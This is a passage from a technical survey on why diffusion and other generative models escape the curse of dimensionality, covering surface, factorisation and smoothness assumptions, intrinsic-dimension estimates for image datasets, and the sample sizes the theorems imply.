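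This calculation fails at points that have no unique nearest surface point, such as the centre of a circle. Early in sampling, the score pushes points towards the mean of the data, which often lies near such places. Most of the proof shows that the random noise rarely leaves a point too close to them. As a result, with steps of t/2, the guaranteed drop in expected distance is about 11% per step instead of 25%. The theorem allows any relative error below 100% in this discrete setting.

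The assumption on the score allows large errors, but it must hold at every point, whereas training controls only the average squared error. The conclusion is also limited because the generated points may approach the surface without covering it, just as a program that always outputs one stored photograph stays on the surface.

### Learning the surface before the density

Li and colleagues explain how a model can learn the surface well and the density badly. In their expansion of the log density, the distance to the surface has a factor of 1/σ², while the density on the surface has a factor of 1. They consider the score of the distribution that a model actually produces and compare it with the true score at noise level σ, taking the largest difference over a bounded region. Under mild conditions, they prove three things about the limit as σ shrinks:

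- If the error is small compared with 1/σ², the output concentrates on the surface.
- If the error merely stays bounded, the output can converge to any distribution with a smooth, positive density on the surface.
- If the error tends to zero, the output converges to the true distribution.

Suppose, for example, that a model has the right surface but the density r instead of q. Its score is then off by roughly the gradient of log(r/q), which stays bounded as σ shrinks. The part of the score that points towards the surface grows without limit, so the error becomes tiny relative to the whole score. For our 32 by 32 images with σ = 0.01, the squared length of the score is about 30 million, while an error of 1 in the part that depends on the density adds only 1 to the squared error. A model could therefore generate realistic pictures in the wrong proportions, which may partly explain why generators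 look so successful.

A diffusion network does not need a vanishing score error at every low noise level. A network error of constant size at noise level σ acts for a time of only about σ², so it moves points along the surface by about σ². Sampling largely settles how points are distributed along the surface earlier, at higher noise levels, where the effects of the surface and the density are less sharply separated. This is why Tang and Yang can prove convergence in W1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't track how errors accumulate during sampling. Their conditions apply more directly to Langevin dynamics, which runs at one low noise level for long enough that a constant error can completely change the distribution along the surface.

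They also show how to sample evenly from the surface with an inaccurate score, by multiplying the score by σ^a, with a between 0 and 2, and running Langevin dynamics. As σ shrinks, the distance term in the log density still grows, because its factor is σ^(a−2), while the density term has a factor of σ^a and goes to zero. If the score error is smaller than order 1/σ, for example, any a between 1 and 2 works. This produces the uniform distribution on the surface, which is useful for exploring possible outputs but is not an estimate of the data distribution.

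Li and colleagues trained a network on a circle and an ellipse and sampled at σ = 0.01. Samples from ordinary Langevin dynamics deviated substantially from the true density, while those from the modified version were close to uniform. They also tried the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts. With tuned settings, the average similarity between images generated from the same prompt fell from 81.24 to 80.76 for furniture and from 87.20 to 87.14 for cars. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence for the theory.

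None of this shows that a diffusion model needs fewer samples to learn the surface than to learn the density, and Li and colleagues leave that question open. For estimators in general, the minimax rates for the two tasks do differ. With s = 3, d = 10, β = 2 and constants of 1, locating the surface to within 0.1 takes about 2,200 samples, while estimating the distribution to within a W1 error of 0.1 takes about 46,000. Tang and Yang's bounds for diffusion models are the same for both tasks in this example, because the surface error, n^(-s/(2β+d)), and the density error, n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)), both equal n^(-3/14). Their bound on the surface error falls faster than their bound on the density error only if the surface is smoother, with s above β + 1.

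## Other kinds of structure that remove the dimension from the rate

A density can fill all D dimensions and still be easy to learn. If the coordinates are independent, for example, we can estimate D one-dimensional densities separately and multiply them. Several structures of this kind remove D from the exponent of the rate. They differ in how well they fit real data and in whether we need to know the structure in advance to design the model.

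### Densities made of small factors

A density is factorisable if it is a product of functions that each involve only a few coordinates:

p(x) = ∏ g_I(x_I),

where each I is a set of coordinates and x_I contains their values. Let r be the size of the largest set. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models*, show that if all the factors have smoothness β, the minimax rate in total variation is n^(-β/(2β+r)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the classical rate with r in place of D. No estimator can improve on it, because r of the coordinates may have an arbitrary smooth joint density.

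Consider a Markov chain of 1,000 variables, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Its density is

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₂) ⋯ p(x₁₀₀₀ | x₉₉₉),

so r = 2. To learn how x₃ depends on x₂, we need only those two columns of the data, and all n samples contribute to this two-dimensional problem. With β = 2 and constants of 1, the rate gives an error of 0.1 at 1,000 samples, compared with 10^502 for an arbitrary smooth density.

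The figure of 1,000 samples is too low because errors add up along the chain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two chains is the sum of the average divergences between their conditional densities. If each of these is about n^(-2/3), the sum is about 1,000·n^(-2/3), and its square root is about 32·n^(-1/3). An error of 0.1 then takes about 32 million samples. The number of samples needed still grows with the length of the chain, but no longer exponentially.

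Two kinds of graph describe such factorisations. In a Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on a few others, its parents, and r is one more than the largest number of parents. In a Markov random field, each variable is independent of the rest given its neighbours. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem shows that a positive density with this property is a product of functions of cliques, sets of variables that are all neighbours of one another, so r is at most the size of the largest clique.

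### Diffusion models that do not know the graph

Kwon and colleagues prove that a diffusion model reaches the optimal rate without being given the graph of which coordinates interact. Its network depends on the ratio β/r but not on that graph. Like Oko and colleagues, they assume a density on a cube with a positive lower bound and extra smoothness near the faces.

The main difficulty is that noise destroys the factorisation. In the Markov chain, knowing x₂ makes x₁ and x₃ independent, but knowing only a noisy copy of x₂ does not. The proof therefore writes the noisy density as an integral of the clean density over D dimensions and approximates the integral by a sum over a grid with m points along each axis. The sum has m^D terms, but each evaluates the same function at a different point, so a network can reuse the same weights for all of them. A convolutional network does the same when it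 applies one filter across a whole picture. The statistical error depends on the number of distinct weights, which is about m, up to logarithmic factors.

The network can be enormous even though it reuses weights. For the 1,000-variable chain and a million samples, the theorem allows layers of about 10^2002 units. *CINDES* (2025), which proposes another estimator with the optimal rate, calls the network in a diffusion-based estimator, apparently this one, computationally intractable. The error bound also includes a factor of (log n)^(2D+2β+1), because the theorem treats D as fixed. With all other constants equal to 1, the bound for the chain is uninformative until n reaches about 10^29,000, far more than the 10^502 samples that the classical rate requires. The theorem therefore gives the right exponent but no useful guarantee when D is large.

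Kwon and colleagues report that Fan and colleagues have since obtained the same rate with ordinary fully connected networks and without the extra smoothness near the faces. They also conjecture that learning the score of only the clean data would give a slower rate, because the score has one derivative fewer than the density. The exponent would then be (β−1)/(2β+r), and the chain would need a million samples instead of 1,000. If the conjecture is right, training on many noise levels has a statistical benefit as well as a computational one.

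Their experiments used five variables that were independent (r = 1), formed a chain (r = 2) or all depended on one another (r = 5). With independent variables, a diffusion model trained on 1,000 samples had a lower W1 error than a kernel estimator with 100,000. In the other two cases, the diffusion model needed only 500 samples to do better. This is surprising for r = 5, where the theory predicts no advantage. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model exploits some other hidden structure, and that the kernel estimator does poorly where the density grows without bound near the edges. The kernel's width also came from a rule of thumb designed for roughly Gaussian data, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Diffusion models can therefore work well on small problems, but the experiments don't establish that factorisation is the reason.

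### Do pictures, sound and text factorise?

In *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) make the strongest case for factorisation in real data. They point out that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, which keeps the data close to a surface, while distant pixels are closer to independent, which spreads the data out. They regard the two assumptions as complementary because a surface describes the local pattern well and a Markov random field describes the global one.

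They estimate a Lipschitz density as a product of networks, one for each clique, and prove that the integrated absolute error, which is twice the total variation distance, falls at the rate n^(-1/(4+r)). The optimal rate is n^(-1/(2+r)), but the estimator they use to prove this is too slow to compute. Both estimators require the graph to be known, unlike the diffusion model of Kwon and colleagues.

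For images, the graph connects each pixel to all others within t steps, counting diagonal steps, so every block of t + 1 by t + 1 pixels is a clique. The paper treats t = 2 as conservative for the 32 by 32 images in CIFAR-10. This gives r = 9 for greyscale images, instead of D = 1,024. With constants of 1, an error of 0.1 takes 10^11 samples at the optimal rate and 10^13 at the rate for the paper's networks, compared with 10^1026 without the structure. Colour triples r to 27, which raises the optimal figure to 10^29. This factorisation removes most of the curse, but a million pictures would still be far too few.

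Their evidence consists of scatterplots of pixel values in 100 images. The correlation between two pixels falls with distance, and it nearly vanishes for pixels four columns apart once a pixel next to one of them is held near its median value. This supports the assumption only weakly, because uncorrelated pixels can still be dependent, and the theorem requires whole regions to be independent given the pixels between them. A proper test would compare images that match on all the surrounding pixels. With t = 2, each pixel has 24 neighbours, and few images in any collection will nearly match in all 24, so the test also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

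Larger photographs probably need a larger t. Vandermeulen and colleagues show a photograph of 640 by 427 pixels with a square region removed, and argue that a border one pixel wide gives too little information about what is missing. A wider border can reveal, for example, that the region contains a cat's face. They suggest that t = 6 is more reasonable. In greyscale this gives r = 49, so an error of 0.1 would require 10^51 samples even at the optimal rate.

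They emphasise that r stays the same when a picture gets larger. That is plausible if the extra pixels show more of the scene. If they instead show the same scene in finer detail, the same context covers more pixels, and doubling the resolution roughly quadruples r.

Sound has a similar problem. Vandermeulen and colleagues argue convincingly that two seconds of a recording, taken a minute apart, are nearly independent once we know what came between them. But if each moment depends on the preceding second, and the recording has 16,000 measurements per second, r is about 16,000. The rate doesn't depend on the length of the recording, but it is still far too slow to be useful. For text, they propose representing each word as a vector and applying the same idea to the sequence of vectors. A short window is at best an approximation here, because although nearby words matter most, a story may mention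 a character again after many chapters.

### Learning one variable at a time

Huang, Chi and Chen (2026), in *Breaking the Curse with BAND*, build a practical estimator from a sparse Bayesian network. They order the variables and assume each one depends directly on at most s of the earlier ones. BAND divides the range of each variable into bins, uses regression to predict the probability of each bin from the earlier variables, and multiplies the predictions. It generates a sample by drawing the variables one after another.

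For continuous data, the total variation error is about D·n^(-1/(3+s)), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Since r = s + 1, the exponent is optimal for Lipschitz densities. The factor D appears because the proof adds up the errors of D regressions. For the 1,000-variable chain, the bound is 1,000·n^(-1/4), which drops below 1 only after 10^12 samples and reaches 0.1 at 10^16. This is still much better than the bound of Kwon and colleagues, and it allows D to grow like a power of n. The theorem also covers time series, in which successive observations depend on one another.

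Generating variables in sequence can make each one depend on many earlier ones, even if it interacts directly with only a few. Suppose each pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale picture interacts only with the pixels directly beside, above and below it, so the largest clique has two pixels. If we generate the picture row by row, a new pixel generally depends on the previous 32 pixels, because any of them may influence it through pixels that have not been generated yet. In BAND's rate, s is then 32, although r is only 2 for the Markov random field.

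The theorem assumes that we know which earlier variables matter. BAND uses CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to find them, and Huang and colleagues leave the analysis of that step to future work. They tested BAND on synthetic data with 10 and 30 variables and between 100 and 1,000 samples, measuring error with a computable stand-in for total variation. In one test, 30 Gaussian variables formed separate blocks. With 1,000 samples, BAND's error fell from 0.082 with three blocks to 0.061 when all the variables were independent, while a normalising flow's error stayed between 0.091 and 0.095. This is direct evidence that BAND benefits from sparsity even when the sparsity pattern is not given in advance.

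They also forecast US unemployment, inflation and the federal funds interest rate, using monthly data since 1959. For each method they computed joint forecast regions meant to contain the outcome with a given probability. Between 2014 and 2019, the share of outcomes inside the regions differed from the intended probability by 0.066 on average for BAND, compared with 0.143 and 0.181 for two standard methods. When they forecast each series separately after August 2022, BAND did worse than both, which they attribute to extreme unemployment figures from the pandemic. These forecasts involve only six variables, so they are weak evidence about high dimensions. Training requires fitting on the order of (D·n^(1/3))² CatBoost models, or about 10^11 for a million 32 by 32 colour images, so BAND is impractical for generating images.

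### Denoising as inference

A network can also avoid the curse by running an efficient denoising algorithm. The score can be calculated directly from the best estimate of the clean data, so any algorithm that computes this estimate also provides the score. Mei and Wu (2023) use this idea in *Deep Networks as Denoising Algorithms* for graphical models, where approximations based only on smoothness suffer from the curse.

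One example is the Ising model, in which each of D coordinates is either 1 or −1 and a matrix describes how strongly each pair interacts. Message passing estimates the clean coordinates by repeatedly updating each estimate, using that coordinate's noisy value and the current estimates of the coordinates it interacts with. One layer of a residual network, which adds a correction to its input, can perform one such update. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) states that a network with L layers needs on the order of D²·L parameters. For 1,000 coordinates and ten layers, that is about ten million, which is a practical size. The argument does not need small cliques, since every pair of coordinates may interact.

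It does require the interactions to be weak enough, which physicists call a high-temperature condition. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so photographs probably do not satisfy it. With strong interactions, a simple formula for the density may not help. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe models of disordered magnets in which a small change in the noise level abruptly changes how much information the noisy data contain about the clean data. Such jumps obstruct diffusion samplers, even though the density is a product of simple factors. In other models of this kind, diffusion succeeds where Langevin dynamics fails.

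*U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) replaces the local graph with a tree. The root represents the general subject of a picture, the hidden variables below it represent increasingly fine details, and the leaves are the pixels. Similar trees describe how grammatical rules produce a sentence. Distant pixels can depend on each other through their common ancestors, which seems more realistic than purely local interaction. Once we integrate out the hidden variables, the density of the pixels need not split into factors that each involve only a few pixels.

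Computing the best guess at the clean pixels takes two passes through the tree. The first combines evidence from the pixels up to the root, and the second sends the results back down, reusing what the first computed. This closely resembles a U-Net, a popular network for diffusion models that shrinks a picture in stages, enlarges it again and links the matching stages directly.

Mei proves that the number of samples needed to learn the denoiser grows only polynomially with D, but the bounds are loose. For the easier task of identifying the root from the leaves, with binary variables, the bound is at most of order D⁴/ε⁶ for an error of ε, ignoring factors that depend on the tree's depth and branching. With 1,000 pixels and an error of 0.1, that is 10^18 samples. The proof also assumes that the network matches the shape of the tree, which is hard to test directly because the hidden variables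 are unobserved.

### Log densities that a small network can represent

Cole and Lu (2024), in *Score-based generative models break the curse of dimensionality*, do not assume that the data occupy few dimensions or that the coordinates interact in small groups. They write the density as

p(x) ∝ exp(−‖x‖²/2 + f(x)),

where f describes how the log density differs from that of a standard Gaussian, and assume that f has a finite Barron norm.

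The Barron norm measures how large the weights of a network with one hidden layer must be to produce f. Such a network adds up units of the form a·max(w·x + b, 0). We write f as an average over possibly infinitely many units and compute the average of |a|·(‖w‖₁ + |b|), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The norm is the smallest value of this average over all such representations of f. For example, |x₁| has a norm of at most 2 in any dimension, because it needs only two units. If we draw m units at random from the representation, their average differs from f by about 1/√m. About ‖f‖²/ε² units therefore give an error of order ε on a ball of fixed radius, and the exponent does not depend on D.

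The score at every noise level is a fairly simple combination of Gaussian averages involving f, so it is also easy for a network to approximate. Cole and Lu deduce that a diffusion model can reach a total variation error of ε with a number of samples that grows as a power of 1/ε, where the exponent does not depend on D. Their theorem gives an exponent slightly above 16, although the accompanying text gives 10. If the constants are 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 10^16 samples with the first exponent and 10^10 with the second. They prove no lower bound, so fewer samples may be enough.

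They also leave open whether the constants grow only polynomially with D. In their example of a mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, the sample size includes a factor of e^(D/2), or about 10^667 for D = 3,072. The paper's title is therefore accurate about the exponent but not about the number of samples the theorem requires.

The assumption fits poorly with data near a surface. The slope of f can't exceed its Barron norm. In the earlier example of 32 by 32 images with noise of size 0.01, the score has a length of about 5,500, so the norm must be at least about that large. The sample size in the theorem includes the fourth power of the norm, which adds a factor of about 10^15. The assumption is hard to test on images because doing so requires their log density, which is what we are trying to learn. The assumption is much more plausible for distributions that differ only gently from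 a Gaussian.

### Uneven smoothness

A density may be much smoother in some directions than in others. If it has smoothness β_i along coordinate i, the best bins are wide in the smooth directions and narrow in the rough ones. To get a bias of ε, we can make the bin's side along coordinate i about ε^(1/β_i). Balancing the bias against the noise as before gives an error of

n^(-1/(2+S)), where S = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + ⋯ + 1/β_D.

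If all the β_i are equal, this is the classical rate. The curse disappears if S stays bounded as D grows, which requires nearly all the directions to be extremely smooth. With D = 3,072, suppose ten directions have smoothness 2 and the rest have smoothness 3,072. Then S is about 6, and an error of 0.1 takes 10^8 samples. If the remaining directions have smoothness 4 instead, S is about 770 and the same error takes 10^772 samples.

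Statisticians call this anisotropic smoothness. Mixed smoothness instead bounds derivatives taken in many coordinates at once, such as the derivative taken once in every coordinate. This derivative has order D, so the assumption becomes stronger as the dimension grows. Oko and colleagues say that their theory of diffusion models applies directly to both classes, though they work out the case of a linear subspace instead. Wu and Maggioni warn that such conditions can become demanding in high dimension.

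There is no obvious reason why the density of photographs should be smoother in some pixels than in others. Changing coordinates might not help either, because near a d-dimensional surface the density changes gradually along d directions and sharply across the other D − d, which is the opposite of what anisotropic smoothness requires.

### Composition and index models

Compositional structure alone does not remove the curse of dimensionality, so the fact that deep networks compose simple functions does not by itself explain their success. Suppose F(x) = f(g(x)), where g reduces the D coordinates to m features. If f leaves its input unchanged, every real-valued function F has this form with m = 1, and learning g is as hard as learning F. Wu and Maggioni cite a proof that smoothness of g can improve the minimax rate for general compositions, but the rate still depends on D.

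The dimension disappears from the rate only if g is simple too. In the VAE theorems of Kwon and Chae and of Chae and colleagues, each function in the composition depends on only a few variables. In an index model, g is linear, so F depends on x only through its projection onto an m-dimensional subspace. Once we know the subspace, we can average over neighbourhoods that have width b along it and are as wide as we like in the other directions. Each neighbourhood then contains about n·b^m samples instead of n·b^D.

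Wu and Maggioni's manifold-index model replaces the flat subspace with a curved surface. The inputs fill a tube around an unknown m-dimensional surface, and F depends only on the surface point nearest to x. The slope of F therefore always points along the surface, in directions that change from place to place. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Group inputs that have similar outputs and lie close together, and use the directions in which each group varies to estimate the direction of the surface.
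2. Improve this estimate by combining the slopes of F at neighbouring points.
3. Predict F by averaging over neighbourhoods that are narrow along the surface and wide across it.

The root mean squared error is n^(-2/(m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the classical rate for β = 2 with m in place of D. With m = 10 and constants of 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10^7 samples. If the surface's volume relative to its reach stays fixed, the required sample size grows only polynomially with D and the number of outputs. The computing time is also polynomial, which many results on compositions do not guarantee. The algorithm doesn't require the surface to be known in advance, but it needs at least m outputs to find all of the surface's directions, and the tube's radius must be less than two thirds of the reach.

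This theorem concerns regression rather than density estimation, but denoising at low noise is a very similar regression problem, because the best guess at the clean point depends mainly on the nearest point on the surface. Denoising has D outputs, more than enough to determine the surface's directions. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires the errors in the outputs to be independent of the inputs, and in denoising they depend on the noisy point.

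## What the rates predict for real images

The theorems about surfaces replace the number of pixels, D, with the intrinsic dimension, d, which avoids the curse of dimensionality only if d is small enough. Most published estimates of d for photographs lie between 10 and 60, and they are probably too low. Even at these values, the rates require more images than the standard datasets contain, unless the density is much smoother than the textbook case of β = 2.

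### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Most estimators of d count neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r^d, so doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2^d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use a version of this idea that Levina and Bickel developed. Let T_j be the distance from a data point to its jth nearest neighbour. If the density is almost constant nearby, the k − 1 neighbours closer than T_k are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, and log(T_k/T_j) is then 1/d on average. To estimate d, one averages

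(1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j), with j running from 1 to k − 1,

over the data points and inverts the result.

With k between 3 and 20, the estimates are 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 13 to 26 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They are 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs usually have 150,528 pixel values each. Images from pairs of ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, give only about 15 to 22, so the estimate depends on the resolution and variety of the images as well as their source.

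Nobody knows the true d for photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that turns 128 noise coordinates into a picture. If all but a few of these coordinates are fixed at zero, the intrinsic dimension of its output is at most the number left free. The table shows their estimates from 10,000 pictures of one breed of dog, for k between 3 and 25.

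| Free noise coordinates | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 11 | 19 |
| 32 | 16 | 28 |
| 64 | 20 | 32 |
| 128 | 20 | 32 |

The method doesn't distinguish 64 free coordinates from 128. The number of free coordinates is only an upper bound on d, so this may be partly because some coordinates barely affect BigGAN's output. But the method also fails when the dimension is certainly high. When Pope and colleagues added 2,560-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, the estimates were between 136 and 197. They suspect there were too few samples.

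Other estimators give different values from this one and from each other. For CIFAR-10, the four that Pope and colleagues tried gave 7, 11, 21 and 96. They prefer the one that gave 21 because it did best on BigGAN images with ten free coordinates. That is a reasonable argument for using it in low dimensions, but little evidence that it works in high ones.

### Why high dimensions look low

Counting neighbours works only if the neighbours are close. Among 1.28 million points spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the nearest one to the centre is about 0.25 away in ten dimensions and 0.87 away in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a ball around the centre that contains even a few neighbours reaches almost to the edge of the data, and for most data points such a ball extends past the edge. The number of neighbours within radius r then grows more slowly than r^d, so the estimate of d is too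 low.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that estimating intrinsic dimension from the two nearest neighbours gives too low a value unless the sample size is exponential in d. Measuring intrinsic dimension is therefore also subject to the curse of dimensionality. They obtain about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class and 45 for the LSUN scene images, and treat both as lower bounds.

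*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a more favorable theorem by Kim and colleagues. For compact surfaces of bounded curvature, the probability that the best estimator gets the dimension wrong falls exponentially with n. This doesn't contradict Salvatore and colleagues, because the theorem doesn't specify its constants, and for large d the decline may become noticeable only at enormous n.

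The bias may also vary too much for us to compare datasets by their estimates. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the bias grows drastically with the true dimension. It also finds that estimates usually rise over the early layers of both image classifiers and language models, even though each layer is a Lipschitz map and so can't increase the intrinsic dimension. A higher estimate therefore doesn't always mean a higher dimension.

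Differences in contrast between images also cause errors in estimates of intrinsic dimension. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) study DANCo, which combines neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours and is among the most accurate methods on clean test surfaces. They generated 70-dimensional Gaussian data and multiplied each point by a random factor, as varying contrast does to images. DANCo's estimate fell from 72 to 23. Low-contrast points lie closer to the other points, so they appear too often among the neighbours and distort the angles.

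Their estimates range from 16 to 34 for two CIFAR-10 classes and from 21 to 59 for two ImageNet classes, depending on the variant. Giving every koala photograph the same average brightness and contrast raised the original DANCo estimate from 25 to 72. This removes two ways the pictures can vary, so it should slightly lower the true dimension, which means that either 25 is far too low or 72 is far too high.

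### Noise, scale and uneven dimension

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. A camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel, so at the finest scale photographs vary in all D directions. *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of low-light pictures, uses only changes in the estimated dimension between light levels, because the absolute estimates are too sensitive to noise and too low when the dimension is high. The dimension of a real dataset therefore depends on the scale at which we measure it, and estimates based on nearest neighbours may not describe the scale that matters to a generator.

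A diffusion model can also be used to estimate d, because it learns the data at many noise levels. Near a d-dimensional surface, the density of the noisy data at a clean point is proportional to σ^(d−D), where σ is the noise level. The slope of the logarithm of this density against log σ is therefore d − D, and one can compute it from the score. Stanczuk and colleagues' diffusion-based estimates for MNIST, quoted by Huang and colleagues, range from 66 to 152 depending on the digit, while Levina and Bickel's method gives 13 or 14 in the same study.

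The diffusion-based figures may well be too high. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) shows that, at low noise, the suitably scaled denoising loss can't fall below d. A denoiser can identify noise pointing away from the surface, but it can't separate noise along the surface from variation in the data. Any imperfection in the network raises the loss, and so raises an estimate of d based on it. *FiGuRO* (2026) reports that the slope method also overestimated d at low noise and when the network was too simple.

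Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested neighbour-based and diffusion-based estimators on artificial data with 900 dimensions in a space of 3,072. Two neighbour-based estimators were off by 825 and 891. Two diffusion-based ones were off by more than 2,100, so they must have returned almost the full ambient dimension. Osada's own method, which counts the directions in which the log density is nearly flat, was off by about 12. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the method behaves on photographs.

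Better networks can't remove the sampling error. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026) prove in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* that, over a range of noise levels, the best possible squared error for the slope at noise level σ is of order 1/(n·σ^d). The quantity n·σ^d is roughly the number of data points within σ of a given point. For 1.28 million images and d = 30, this number drops below 1 when σ is less than about 0.63 of the unit of length. A larger σ includes enough neighbours but adds a bias of order σ² from curvature and from changes in the density.

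A single dimension d may also not describe real images correctly. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that most real data have branches and a dimension that varies from place to place, so they don't form a manifold. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces with different estimated dimensions. The theorems need only modest changes if these surfaces are well separated, but if they cross, points near the crossing have no unique nearest surface point. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) notes that the reach of the union of the surfaces can then be zero, which violates an assumption of most of the smooth-surface theorems.

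When dimension varies across the data, the largest d eventually sets the rate, but it may matter little at realistic sample sizes. Suppose nine tenths of photographs lie on 20-dimensional surfaces and the rest on 60-dimensional ones. With 1.28 million images and constants of 1, the 20-dimensional part contributes about 0.45 to the raw sample's W1 error and the 60-dimensional part only about 0.08, because a tenth of the mass can't add much error however badly we estimate it.

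### How many images the rates require

If the constants in the rates are 1, a W1 error of 0.1 takes 10^d samples at the raw-sample rate and 10^((2β+d)/(β+1)) at the optimal rate for smooth densities. For d = 30, in the lower part of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet, that is 10^30 images at the raw-sample rate and 10^11.3, or about 200 billion, at the smooth rate with β = 2.

ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, or 10^6.1. For that number to be enough, (2β + 30)/(β + 1) must be at most 6.1, so β must be at least about 6. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other values of d.

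| d | Source of the estimate | Images needed, raw sample | Images needed, β = 2 | β for which 1.28 million images suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, highest value from Pope and colleagues' preferred method | 10^13 | 5 × 10^5 | 1.7 |
| 26 | Same method: CIFAR-10, highest; ImageNet, lowest | 10^26 | 10^10 | 4.8 |
| 30 | Lower part of the ImageNet range | 10^30 | 2 × 10^11 | 5.8 |
| 43 | Same method: ImageNet, highest | 10^43 | 5 × 10^15 | 9.0 |
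| 72 | Koalas with equal contrast | 10^72 | 2 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 130 | MNIST, typical diffusion-based value | 10^130 | 5 × 10^44 | 30 |

MNIST has only 60,000 training images. If its dimension is 13, that is enough when β = 3, which is plausible. If its dimension is 130, β would have to be 45, and the rates would not explain even the generation of handwritten digits.

Low intrinsic dimension accounts for most of the gap between classical theory and practice. For arbitrary smooth densities on all 150,528 pixel values, the W1 rate with β = 2 requires about 10^50,000 images. Replacing D with d = 30 reduces this to 10^11.3, which is still about 170,000 times the size of ImageNet. Additional smoothness could close the remaining gap, but nobody seems to have measured β for photographs, and measuring it would require detecting fine variations in a density we can hardly estimate. A β of 6 also requires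 a surface with seven bounded derivatives, but moving a sharp edge across a picture changes individual pixels abruptly.

Without smoothness, a generator's error shrinks no faster than the error from storing the training images. With 1.28 million images and d = 30, both rates give an error of 0.63, while the rate for smoothness β = 2 gives 0.29.

The verdict also depends heavily on the target error, which was an arbitrary choice. For d = 30 and β = 2, the smooth rate asks for:

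- about 840,000 images for an error of 0.3,
- about 80 million for 0.2,
- about 5 × 10^22 for 0.01.

ImageNet is thus large enough for a target of 0.3 and far too small for 0.2. No theorem establishes what W1 error a convincing generator needs. When the constants are 1, the unit of length is roughly the size of the surface, so an error of 0.3 is large because mass has to move, on average, nearly a third of the way across. A larger dataset lowers the required smoothness more gradually. With a billion images and d = 30, β = 3 is enough for an error of 0.1.

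### Constants that depend on the number of pixels

Setting the constants to 1 understates the sample sizes that most of the theorems require. If a bound has a constant C in front of the rate, the required sample size grows by a factor of C^((2β+d)/(β+1)). For d = 30 and β = 2, the exponent is 11.3, so doubling C multiplies the required number of images by about 2,600. Constants that grow with D can therefore greatly increase the required sample size, but Wu and Maggioni complain that authors often leave them implicit, even in recent papers that claim to avoid the curse.

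The table applies the known constants to 32 by 32 colour images, again for d = 30, β = 2 and a W1 error of 0.1. It sets all other factors to 1 and omits the small loss δ in Azangulov and colleagues' exponent.

| Bound | Dependence of the constant on D | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Divol's kernel estimator | None | 2 × 10^11 |
| Azangulov and colleagues, diffusion | √D | 10^31 |
| Tang and Yang, diffusion, according to Azangulov and colleagues | D^(β+d/2) | 10^683 |
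| Fu and colleagues, diffusion, if the degree is exactly d | D^d | 10^1197 |
| Tang and Yang, diffusion, according to Fu and colleagues | e^D | about 10^15,000 |
| For comparison: the D-dimensional rate with a constant of 1 | None | 10^1025 |

The factor √D only reflects the unit of length. The other diffusion bounds, however, give no useful guarantee, and two of them require more images than the rate derived without assuming a surface.

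Several other theorems, including those for GANs by Chae and by Stéphanovitch and colleagues, leave open how their bounds depend on D. Chakraborty and colleagues require only that the constants in their diffusion bound not depend on n, and their flow-matching paper uses the same convention. The flow-matching paper claims that the rates "remain meaningful in high-dimensional regimes". This is therefore true of the exponent, but unproven for the error itself when, for example, D = 49,152, the size they give for a 128 by 128 colour image.

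Wu and Maggioni's polynomial bound for regression requires that the ratio of the surface's volume to the mth power of its reach stay fixed, where m is the surface's dimension. This condition is demanding because, at m = 30, halving the reach without changing the volume multiplies the ratio by about a billion.

Divol's result shows that the statistical problem doesn't force the constant to grow with D. The enormous constants for neural networks probably come from the proofs, which have to construct a network explicitly and count its weights. But until someone proves a better bound, the theorems establish only that a trained model's error eventually falls at the fast rate, perhaps only at sample sizes far larger than any realistic one.

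The true constants may even be favourable. For example, a 30-dimensional box could have ten sides of length 1 and twenty of length 0.05. Ignoring the short sides moves a point by only about 0.06 on average, so for a target error of 0.1 the box is nearly 10-dimensional. The raw sample then needs about 10^10 points rather than 10^30. The distribution of photographs may have a similar shape. Salvatore and colleagues compute the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the data along their principal directions. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few dominate. For each class of CIFAR-10 it is only about 10. This suggests that 10^30 may be far too pessimistic for coarse accuracy, though the low ratio doesn't help with fine accuracy, which also depends on the short directions.

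### Testing the prediction on synthetic pictures

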